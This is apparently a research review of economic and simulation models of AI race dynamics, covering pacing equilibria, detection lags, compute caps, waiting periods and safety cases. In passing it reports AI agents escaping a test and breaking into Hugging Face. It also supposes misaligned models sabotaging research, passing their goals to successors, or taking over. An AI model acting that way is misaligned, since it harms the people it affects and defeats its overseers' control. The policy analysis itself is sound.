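A leader slightly above the threshold may also race a little further before it waits. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh where safety advances at a speed of 0.9, the leader and follower both race at first, keeping the gap between them constant. An outsider who saw only this phase would think it was an ordinary race. The leader then pauses until the follower catches up, after which both wait for safety. The leader accepts the extra danger in exchange for a period of higher profit.

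### The threat of renewed racing

Firms can also sustain a slowdown by threatening to race if either breaks it. Under a rule called a grim trigger, both firms move at the pace of safety as long as both always have, and after any departure they race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, this rule can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability they will reach. In the example, this again requires an effective hazard of at least 0.5. The threat therefore does not help below the lower cut-off, where both firms prefer joint racing.

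The threat works only if a firm is willing to carry it out. Above the upper cut-off it may not be, since a leader in a race would rather slow down, but pacing there is stable without any threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause. If one catches the other advancing, it can restart its own programme, which recovers its share of strategic control but costs money and raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. On the paper's illustrative values, restarting brings a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

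Those values set survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of either number. If both countries valued survival at more than 3, neither would gain by restarting, but each would still gain by cheating until they valued survival at 8. Between 3 and 8, each country could cheat, knowing that the other would rather tolerate it than join a more dangerous race.

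Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm would also start a permanent race. False alarms don't occur in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms see each other's capability exactly, but they could with real monitoring. A milder rule, such as racing only until the gap closes, would limit the harm from mistakes but deter less.

Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety either. In the middle range, if a firm's profit grows fast enough while it races alone (α greater than r plus the hazard), the firms can earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing. The threat of a permanent race enforces this arrangement too, so the danger never ends even though both firms keep their promises.

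Fudenberg and Koh also ask what a firm can guarantee itself by pausing without an agreement. Its rival is then alone at the frontier and has its own reason to wait for safety, since a disaster would end the rival's profits too. That wait also protects the firm that paused. When safety moves more than half as fast as a racing firm and r exceeds α, each firm therefore has a guaranteed minimum payoff in every stable outcome, which caps the probability of disaster by any given date. But wherever a full race is stable, the cap is at least as high as the risk of a full race, so it offers real protection only when hazards are high.

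### Why the speed of detection matters

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm deploys each new model a fixed lag L after building it, and that its rival sees the model only then. Profit and danger also begin at deployment. A firm that secretly races can advance for L time units before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps permanently because both firms race from then on.

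With a constant hazard λ, secret racing is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) ÷ k + e^(−kL) ÷ (r − α + β + λ), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first part is the profit while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after it finds out. Continued pacing is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4 in the example. Pacing continues as long as B(L) does not exceed this value.

At a hazard of 0.8, k is 2.3 and the formula becomes 0.435 − 0.078 × e^(−2.3L). With no lag, secret racing is worth 0.357 and nobody tries it. At a lag of 0.35 it reaches 0.4, and any longer lag makes it worthwhile. The cheater then has a lead of 0.17. Compared with two firms that are level at the same frontier, it earns 19% more and its rival 30% less. The same calculation for other hazards gives the longest lag that pacing can survive:

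| Constant hazard | Average time to disaster in a race | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 1.0 or less | Any |

If a racing firm took a year to gain one unit of capability, a lag of 0.35 would be about four months and a lag of 0.09 about one month. If it took 30 years, as it would for a firm that discounts at 10% a year, the lags would be about ten years and just under three. So a regulator cannot use the model to work out how many weeks of secrecy are too many. But the general pattern carries over. Fast detection matters most when the danger is moderate, and firms that fear disaster enough will hold back even if they cannot watch each other.

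This also explains why slow detection seemed to matter so little in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*. The paper's main example sets the hazard at twice the growth a firm gets from racing, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

Fast detection makes a slowdown possible but does not start one by itself, because a race between the two firms remains stable at every detection lag. Transparency also gives a firm that wants a slowdown a reason to reveal its progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside a company and track its unreleased models, and they give METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as an example. It is unclear whether such methods could work between rival governments.

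The lag model understates the danger by assuming that an unreleased model cannot cause a disaster, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test. Including the danger from unreleased models would make secret racing somewhat less tempting, because the risk would begin before the profit. Detection at deployment might also come after the harm.

### Followers that differ from the leader

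Fudenberg and Koh's two firms have the same top speed, profit formula and patience, but a follower with much less computing power could not race as fast. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and moving at 0.5, a follower with a top speed of 1 catches up in 0.2 time units, one with a top speed of 0.75 takes 0.4, and one with a top speed of 0.5 never catches up. A leader with far more compute than its follower could therefore spend longer advancing only as fast as safety improves, perhaps without losing its lead at all.

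The leader and follower can also differ in their attitudes. A follower that doubts the danger has no reason to slow down when it catches up, and the leader that waited ends up with the 0.3396 in the earlier table.

The firms in the model do not learn from each other either. Gan's follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has discovered, and it picks up less as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

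ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower six months behind needs 12 months in Gan's calibration, with copying supplying 81% of its progress at first. That percentage is not a measurement. Gan took the six and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out how much copying they imply.

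If the estimate is roughly right, a leader loses less by waiting than in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the same calibration, a leader that kept 0.9% of its compute on capability research, against 50% at full speed, would stay ahead because the follower's own research is so much slower. Copying would also erode a cheating firm's head start, which Fudenberg and Koh treat as permanent.

A slowdown looks better in a model where only the frontier is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower below the threshold is harmless, however careless it is. In Gan's model, the follower has its own catastrophe risk and accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. When both race, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length.

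These figures depend on what happens after one country finishes. Gan assumes that the first country to reach AI better than the top human experts can make the other's programme safe, for instance by a defensive intervention. Under that assumption, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% risk. If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. In Gan's calibration, a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that delays the use of new models in research each lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but raise the world's chance of one when the follower races. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower catching up in this way would mean that the leader's wait had succeeded.

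Both models have only two players. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling on the frontier also holds for more firms, but they do not prove a similar extension for firms that can restart. Tan also has reservations about two-player models, since private companies and smaller states may be in the race too. A leader that waited for one follower to catch up might then find that another did not intend to slow down.

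### Who pays for safety progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. A slowdown therefore gives safety time to catch up but does not speed it up, although supporters of a slowdown usually also want to move compute into safety research. Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.6 moves from the range where both outcomes are possible to the range where only pacing is stable. In Gan's calibration, a lab that quadruples its safety share from 5% to 20% learns 1.5 times as fast, which would be enough to raise g from 0.5 to 0.75 if the same ratio applied here.

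Faster safety progress does not always end the race, however. When the hazard grows in proportion to how far capability exceeds the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety improves almost as fast as capability, because the gap widens so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build.

Tan expects the opposite effect from letting players choose how much to spend on safety, because those who had spent more would have a stronger reason to finish first. The models differ in who benefits from safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold protects both firms equally, so safety progress makes waiting more attractive to each, though each would also like the other to pay for the research. In Tan's model, each player's safety spending protects only the systems that player builds. Publishing safety methods would make the real race more like the one Fudenberg and Koh model.

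A government may be unwilling to let a rival catch up, even one that has promised to slow down afterwards. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain that keeps the leader ahead in the dangerous technology. The follower agrees not to pursue it, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of leading are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

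## A calibrated model of one lab slowing alone

Few of the numbers in the games above correspond to calendar months or to shares of a real company's compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses both to model three labs in one country that share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. In this model, a lab that slows down alone removes a little over a quarter of the risk that all three labs would remove if each slowed down by the same amount.

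### From compute to capability

The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period and measures capability from 0 at its start to 1 at its end. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. A lab picks a share x of its compute for capability research and keeps to it throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Capability grows at

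speed = research productivity × √(x × compute).

A lab's speed grows with the square root of its research compute, so it needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Productivity rises tenfold over the period, since better models help to build their successors. A lab that puts 50% of its compute into research takes about 15 months to get halfway and finishes in 18.

Finishing takes the same accumulated research effort whatever the share. This gives a formula for T, the length of the takeoff period in months:

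2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At x = 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays arrival by only about four months. If speed were proportional to research compute and compute did not grow, the lab would need 36 months. The square root alone would reduce that to 25.5 months. Growth in compute accounts for the rest of the reduction, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each level of capability.

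### What a month of delay is worth

The model includes two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger AI model whose properties are still unknown, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers both hazards at every later level. In the calibration, one year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36.

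Gan weighs the safety knowledge gained in a month of delay against the longer exposure and calls the net effect the value of a month. Gan measures this value as the fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over time. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. For a lab at 50% research, one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which Gan reports as 8.3% a month.

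Whether this value is positive or negative depends on how well safety research works. If labs learned nothing from it, delay would only add exposure, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### Two reasons to go too fast

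A lab gains in two ways from arriving a month earlier. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25% at its monthly discount rate, and it has better odds of winning the prize, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. For a lab that starts level with its rivals, the better odds add 2.5% to its expected payoff for each month gained, so arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% in total.

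Against this gain, a lab weighs the danger. Each lab produces a third of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A lab that slows alone reduces the total by only a third as much as a joint slowdown would, and its two rivals enjoy the same protection without paying for it. This is the hazard externality. A lab will accept another month of delay only if

value of a month ≥ 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

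Under a common rule, all three labs arrive together and nobody's odds change, so another month is worthwhile down to a value of 0.25%. The results are very far apart:

| | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
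| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Either force alone would leave the labs fairly slow, but together they multiply, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it before the other force, and 39% if Gan removes it after.

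These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be, but gives no evidence that it is that strong. The model also leaves customer revenue out of a lab's payoff. With four labs instead of three, each spends 95% of its compute on research and serves no customers, which a company that has to pay for its chips could not do for long.

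With two labs, research falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. Its firms divide a fixed pool of resources and shift it from safety to speed, whereas Gan's labs each keep their own compute as others join. Gan's result for research shares is less robust than the result for risk. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead of taking a slice of a fixed total, labs may choose lower research shares as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

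### A research share of 0.06%

The 69-month figure implies an extreme rule, with a research share of only 0.06%. Putting T = 69 into the arrival formula gives 2^(69/12) = 53.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.83 gives 28.9, the square root of 50% ÷ x. The research share x is then 50% ÷ 834, or 0.06%, which matches the share Gan reports. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to run all its capability research on about 1.1 of its 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

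Such a rule is close to a halt that lasts for years. A lab following it would take until month 58 to have as much research compute as a racing lab starts with. It would reach the middle of the capability scale at month 64 and the top less than five months later. Nearly all of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. Lifland and colleagues object to fixed research shares because they think extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research.

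A share this small would also be hard to enforce, since safety research can advance capabilities too. Lifland and colleagues assume that a lab using 25% of its compute for safety research gets as much capability progress from it as from another 5% in capability research. At the same ratio, the 5% that Gan's labs use for safety would advance capabilities as much as 1% in capability research, about 17 times what the rule allows. The takeoff period would then last 45 months instead of 69. The common rule that limits delay to 12 months is a better guide to what a real rule might achieve, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

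### When one lab slows and the others do not

Gan next holds one lab at a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The last column of this table follows from the model's contest formula:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab is restrained | Catastrophe if all three are | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
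| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

The rivals slow down a little. With one competitor nearly out of the contest, each of the other two expects to win about half the time, so a further month of head start adds about 2.3% to its payoff instead of 2.5%. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the labs' value, a modest slowdown by one lab would instead make its rivals speed up.

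Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own models. If it cut research to 0.06% and its rivals did not react, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 61%. The rivals' response lowers it further, to 57%. The drop to 61% depends on the assumption that each lab produces a third of the danger regardless of who is ahead. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, only the frontier is dangerous, so a lab that dropped back while two others raced side by side would remove none of the danger.

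The restrained lab's loss depends heavily on how far it goes. The model's payoff formula combines survival, delay and the chance of the prize. Under this formula, a lab that goes down to 0.06% loses about a fifth of its expected value, while a lab that stops at 10% loses at most 3% and still lowers everyone's chance of catastrophe by seven percentage points. The loss from moderate restraint is small because the lab's own survival is at stake and the assumed danger is high. A lab that thought the danger was small would expect a larger loss.

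A voluntary promise by all three labs to adopt the common share would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. More safety research does not remove the incentive to race either. If every lab must give 25% of its compute to safety, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it is 4.1%. The labs also offset part of the gain from better safety methods by speeding up. If safety research were 1.25 times as productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, which brings the risk to 66%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

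### A country that slows alone

A country that slows all its labs under a common rule is still slowing down alone. In Gan's two-country version of the model, a research share of 0.06% lets the racing follower overtake the leader after about 13.6 months, so the leading country could not stay on the 69-month path and keep its lead.

With a constant share of 0.85%, the leader only just keeps its lead, and the follower catches up as the leader finishes at month 47. The chance of a catastrophe in either country is then 72%, only a little below the 80% when both race. The follower causes most of that risk, because a longer takeoff gives its less careful programme more time at dangerous levels. The best constant share is 2.5%, which lowers the chance to 57%.

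Adding safety research helps more than adjusting speed. With 5% of compute in capability research and 25% in safety, the chance of catastrophe is 41%. With the leader's 12-month pause described earlier, it is 29%, because the leader moves the freed research compute into safety and then returns to full speed. If the first country to finish cannot make the other's programme safe, the chance is 83% with the 2.5% share and 94% with the pause.

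### Publishing every finding

Labs in Gan's model would also slow down, without any limit on research, if each immediately published every capability finding, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source. All the labs would then share one frontier and arrive together, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

A shared frontier would also remove the hazard externality. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but adds only a third as much to the hazard as a joint speed-up would. On a shared frontier, its research moves both the common arrival date and the common hazard by a third as much as the same effort by all three, so each lab makes the same trade-off as the common rule. Average research falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if the contest ended but the labs kept separate frontiers.

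Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and in the fitted contest a three-month delay would improve its odds against each rival by up to 25%. Labs also keep some research private, which restores a reason to hurry. Finally, foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish, an effect the model leaves out.

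Lifland and colleagues apply similar reasoning on a smaller scale. They would make companies publish the code and results of their required safety research, so that a company that used the compute meant for this research on capability work would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. They are less keen on one country publishing all its research without an international deal, though they think this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

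In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) fears that openness about source code and science could make a race more dangerous by leaving competitors so close together when advanced AI arrives that none can win while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. Bostrom also notes that copying an idea takes effort, so its originator keeps an advantage for a while even after publishing it. In Gan's terms, this lag is a delay in release, and part of the contest remains despite it. Partial openness could therefore shrink the leader's margin for caution without removing the prize, which would be worse than either secrecy or full publication.

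A publication may spur a rival even if it contains no methods. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that can publish proof that its system is dangerous. The warning helps defenders prevent accidents, but competitors can also learn from it that they are falling behind. The labs with the most valuable contested leads lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they have the strongest reason to withhold such findings.

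### Where the numbers stop working

The 75% chance of catastrophe is an assumed input to the model. Lifland and colleagues offered it, along with the 18-month takeoff, "for the sake of example". They also supposed that outside risk assessments could cut the chance to about 40%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by treating that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause, which is a different policy from outside risk assessments.

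A lower starting risk shrinks the benefit of coordination. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose a 50% research share, because a month of delay is worth so little that discounting and the hazard externality alone push them past that share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan expects the right input to be higher because the surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but a reader who accepts the survey figures can't use the fitted race.

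Delay gains less in a shorter takeoff because the same total danger falls within fewer months, which makes each month of exposure worse. In an 18-month takeoff, an extra month at 50% research reduces danger by 10.8% through added safety knowledge and increases it by 2.6% through exposure. In a nine-month takeoff, the reduction is 11.0% and the increase is 6.4%. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, a lab whose rivals choose 50% does better by nearly stopping or by going all out, so the assumed race is not stable. The median forecasts Gan cites for takeoff length run from 9 to 18 months, so some fall below this threshold.

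If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it, the labs in the nine-month case spend 95% of their compute on research and finish in seven months, with a 77% chance of catastrophe. A common rule lowers the chance to 9.8%, so slowing together still helps when the assumed 50% race no longer holds.

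## Simulations of how much time each slowdown rule buys

The labs in Gan's model pick one research share and keep it to the end of the takeoff. The rules under debate also include a wait before a new model may help with research and a late start for a large training run. The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several of these rules, including about a year from capping research compute at 15% and two or three days from starting one large training run six weeks late.

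### How the model works

The AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI progress, follows a leading lab as AI takes over its research. The capability of the lab's best model depends on

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency,

where software efficiency is how much capability the lab's methods get out of each unit of compute. Buying chips raises the first factor. Research raises the second, at a speed that depends on three things:

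- experiment compute, on which the lab tries out new methods
- research labour, meaning the people and AI models that write code and run experiments
- research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running

The model simulates recursive self-improvement by having AI add first to labour and later to taste. This loop is held back because ideas get harder to find as the lab uses up the easy ones, and because labour cannot fully replace compute. Ten times as many coders sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting for results. So speeding up overall progress 1.7 times takes far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

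Some simulations leave out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), software progress depends on experiment compute and not on AI labour, so halving compute growth halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. A rule about which AI models may help with research would have no effect there, because AI does none of the research, and waiting periods likewise buy time only if AI speeds up research.

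The AI Futures Project measures how long a slowdown delays certain AI milestones. The first is an automated coder, which a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The second is a superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every task and can do nearly all white-collar work.

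### The speed-up at the start

A simulation that begins in late 2026 needs an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues use these two numbers to estimate that AI speeds up research 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4, so the starting point is very uncertain.

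Less than three months before this estimate, the model's most aggressive set of forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the histories to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher was "likely" in 2027, and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down.

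*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) starts from the same METR report and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. The two forecasts are not independent evidence, since both rely on one assessment of one company, and the 80% figure in that assessment is a guess.

The initial speed-up from AI also limits how much a rule on using AI in research can slow a lab at first. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, a lab that stopped using it for research would fall to about 59% of its present pace. A lab that only had to use a slightly older model would slow much less. If AI made research ten times as fast, giving it up would cut the pace by 90%, and a rule that held back new models could slow research far more.

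### The estimates

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates waiting periods with the same model Lifland used, but measures the delay to superintelligence.

| Rule | Endpoint | Delay | Assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Starts January 2027 and covers every improvement in a model | Lifland |
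| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | As above | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Applies throughout the takeoff | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | As above | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Research continues with the best model already in use | Gould and Bostock |
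| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | As above | Gould and Bostock |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Other research continues | Lifland |
| Research compute capped at 15% | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Starts January 2027 | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, so the delay in a particular takeoff could be much longer or shorter. Lifland also calls the assumptions about the longer wait generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab could keep using small improvements as they came. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate. Its endpoint is the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research rapidly accelerates itself, and this is less precise than either milestone.

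### Why a short wait costs little

During a waiting period the lab goes on training, and its researchers go on using the best model that has finished its own wait. How much this costs depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the models doing the research, and would double every four months if there were no wait. With a wait, today's speed reflects the models of some weeks ago, and the growth rate g satisfies

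g = g₀ × e^(−g × length of wait),

where g₀ is the growth rate without one. A two-month wait then stretches the doubling time from 4 months to 5.2. In a faster takeoff, where speed would have doubled every month, the same wait stretches the doubling time to two months, which halves the growth rate.

A wait therefore slows AI development only a little when progress is slow, and more when it is fast. Lifland and colleagues count this in the rule's favour in their August proposals, because a fast takeoff is more dangerous and people who doubt that one is coming lose little by agreeing to the rule. The equation also implies that delays grow with distance, because each later step in the loop starts from a slower one. The 14-day wait delays the first milestone by about two weeks, the second by four and superintelligence by five.

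Amodei has called the 60-day wait a control rod for the automation loop, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants for alignment research. The wait provides 126 days, about a third of one year. It is only one of five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation, though, so the other four would have to provide most of the delay to reach his goal.

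The 14-day version, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, drew harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and the critical level. Six waits would add only 84 days even if each one stopped all progress. In the simulation, work continues during the waits, and the delay is less than half of that.

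Longer waits slow progress much more. The August proposals include letting labs use only models at least nine months old for capability research. By the equation above, a nine-month wait would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 8.4 months. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. The public would also get to use each model before the lab's researchers did.

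Small choices in the rule also matter. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait that starts when a developer registers a particular saved version of a model with an auditor. The wait would be 10 days at first and could rise to 90, and the developer could keep training that version during it. Forbidding further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused research pile up.

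### Why postponing one run costs almost nothing

Because of that backlog of unused research, starting a training run late sets a lab back very little. A lab that starts its next big run six weeks late can spend those weeks on experiments and begin the run with better methods. In the AI Futures simulation, the six-week wait leaves the lab only two or three days behind. Lifland thinks the model understates the true delay, but only slightly.

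Lifland calls the accumulated research a software overhang and lists two dangers in it. Capability may jump when the run finally starts, and until then a follower might steal the methods and use them first. Because of the theft risk, a leader that postponed training without slowing its research could lose its lead to a rival with enough chips to train the model first.

### Why a cap buys more

A research compute cap slows every experiment from the first day. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, so a 15% cap cuts that compute to less than a quarter. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the cap returns its research compute to the level of about a year earlier. Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff gives 16.6 months at a 64% share and 25.4 at 15%, a delay of nearly nine months. That is reasonably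 close to Larsen and Dean's figure of a year, but the agreement is weaker evidence because Gan took the takeoff length from the AI Futures Project.

A cap on the share of compute used for research lets research compute grow as the company buys chips. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, mentions a stricter version that would limit research to 10% of the compute companies have at the end of 2026. If compute doubled every six months, a lab under the 15% rule would be using 24 times as much research compute by the end of 2028 as one under the fixed limit.

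The definition of capability research has to be broad, or labs will move work outside the cap. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. In their example, the company trains on the output of some of the compute that serves customers, so they count that compute too. A lab could also have an outside firm generate training data with the lab's models and then buy the data, so Lifland and colleagues would forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a progressive tax on research compute below a hard cap, with a limit on the size of single training runs as a backstop against evasion.

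A constant cap stretches each stage of the takeoff by roughly the same proportion, so it adds the most months to the early stages, which take longest anyway. Lifland and colleagues want the extra months late in the takeoff, so they object to fixed shares. The same essay on slowing AI argues that a brake a regulator can tighten or loosen is better than a fixed pause, because nobody knows in advance when the critical period will come, and a pause that comes too early is spent on work of little value.

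In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project would combine a compute cap with a long deployment lag, because the cap takes effect immediately and the lag does more later. They rate caps as equal to or slightly better than lags, but think the difference is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block the internal use of new models instead of moving compute.

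### What happens to the lead

Each delay in the table is a date for the leader. The public version of the AI Futures simulation places a leading American lab alongside a Chinese one, but a delay to the leader's milestone leaves open how far behind the follower then is. That depends on

lead left = lead before − leader's delay + follower's delay.

Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months. If the Chinese lab kept its old schedule, the 60 to 90 day wait would leave a lead of two to six months at the first milestone. By the second milestone, the United States would be somewhere between 4.5 months ahead and one month behind. The 14-day wait would shorten the lead by about one month by then. A cap that delayed the leader by a year would put China four to eight months ahead.

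These are worst cases, because a follower with less to copy also slows. But by the AI Futures Project's estimate, which Gan also used, a complete halt would still use up the American lead in about a year. That estimate applies only roughly to a cap, because a capped leader keeps producing models and methods that others can copy, but it suggests that the strongest rule in the table would use up most or all of the lead.

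Larsen and Dean do not expect their cap to last. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more durable regime, including an international one. Lifland and colleagues add that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. They also think the American lead at the most dangerous levels might grow if labs used the slower period to protect their models from theft. A leader that races now, they note, might lose its best model to a spy soon after building it.

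### Caps or safety cases

A cap applies no matter how good the lab's safeguards are. The main alternative ties the pace to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the lab has to stop until it fixes the problem.

Amodei wants capabilities to advance only as fast as risk prevention can keep up, and would block the training or use of models whose safety and security had not improved in step with their abilities. Under this rule, a lab with good safeguards loses no time. Unlike a compute cap, the rule also gives a lab a reason to withdraw a model that it catches trying to pass on its own goals to a successor. A lab would also have a reason to choose a safer method even if it uses ten times as much compute, because that method lowers its assessed risk.

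Lifland and colleagues accept all this in their August proposals. They think the best rule would be a ceiling on assessed risk, if a government could run it well. Their example allows each of three companies about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Over an 18-month takeoff, that adds up to a 42% chance (1 − 0.99^54), close to the 40% they think the United States could reach while staying ahead of China.

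Westover, writing for the same group three months later, opposes relying on safety cases now. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to judge confusing arguments under heavy commercial pressure. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, and the companies would then carry on with official approval. A regulator could also favour one company over another more easily than under a rule based on chip counts.

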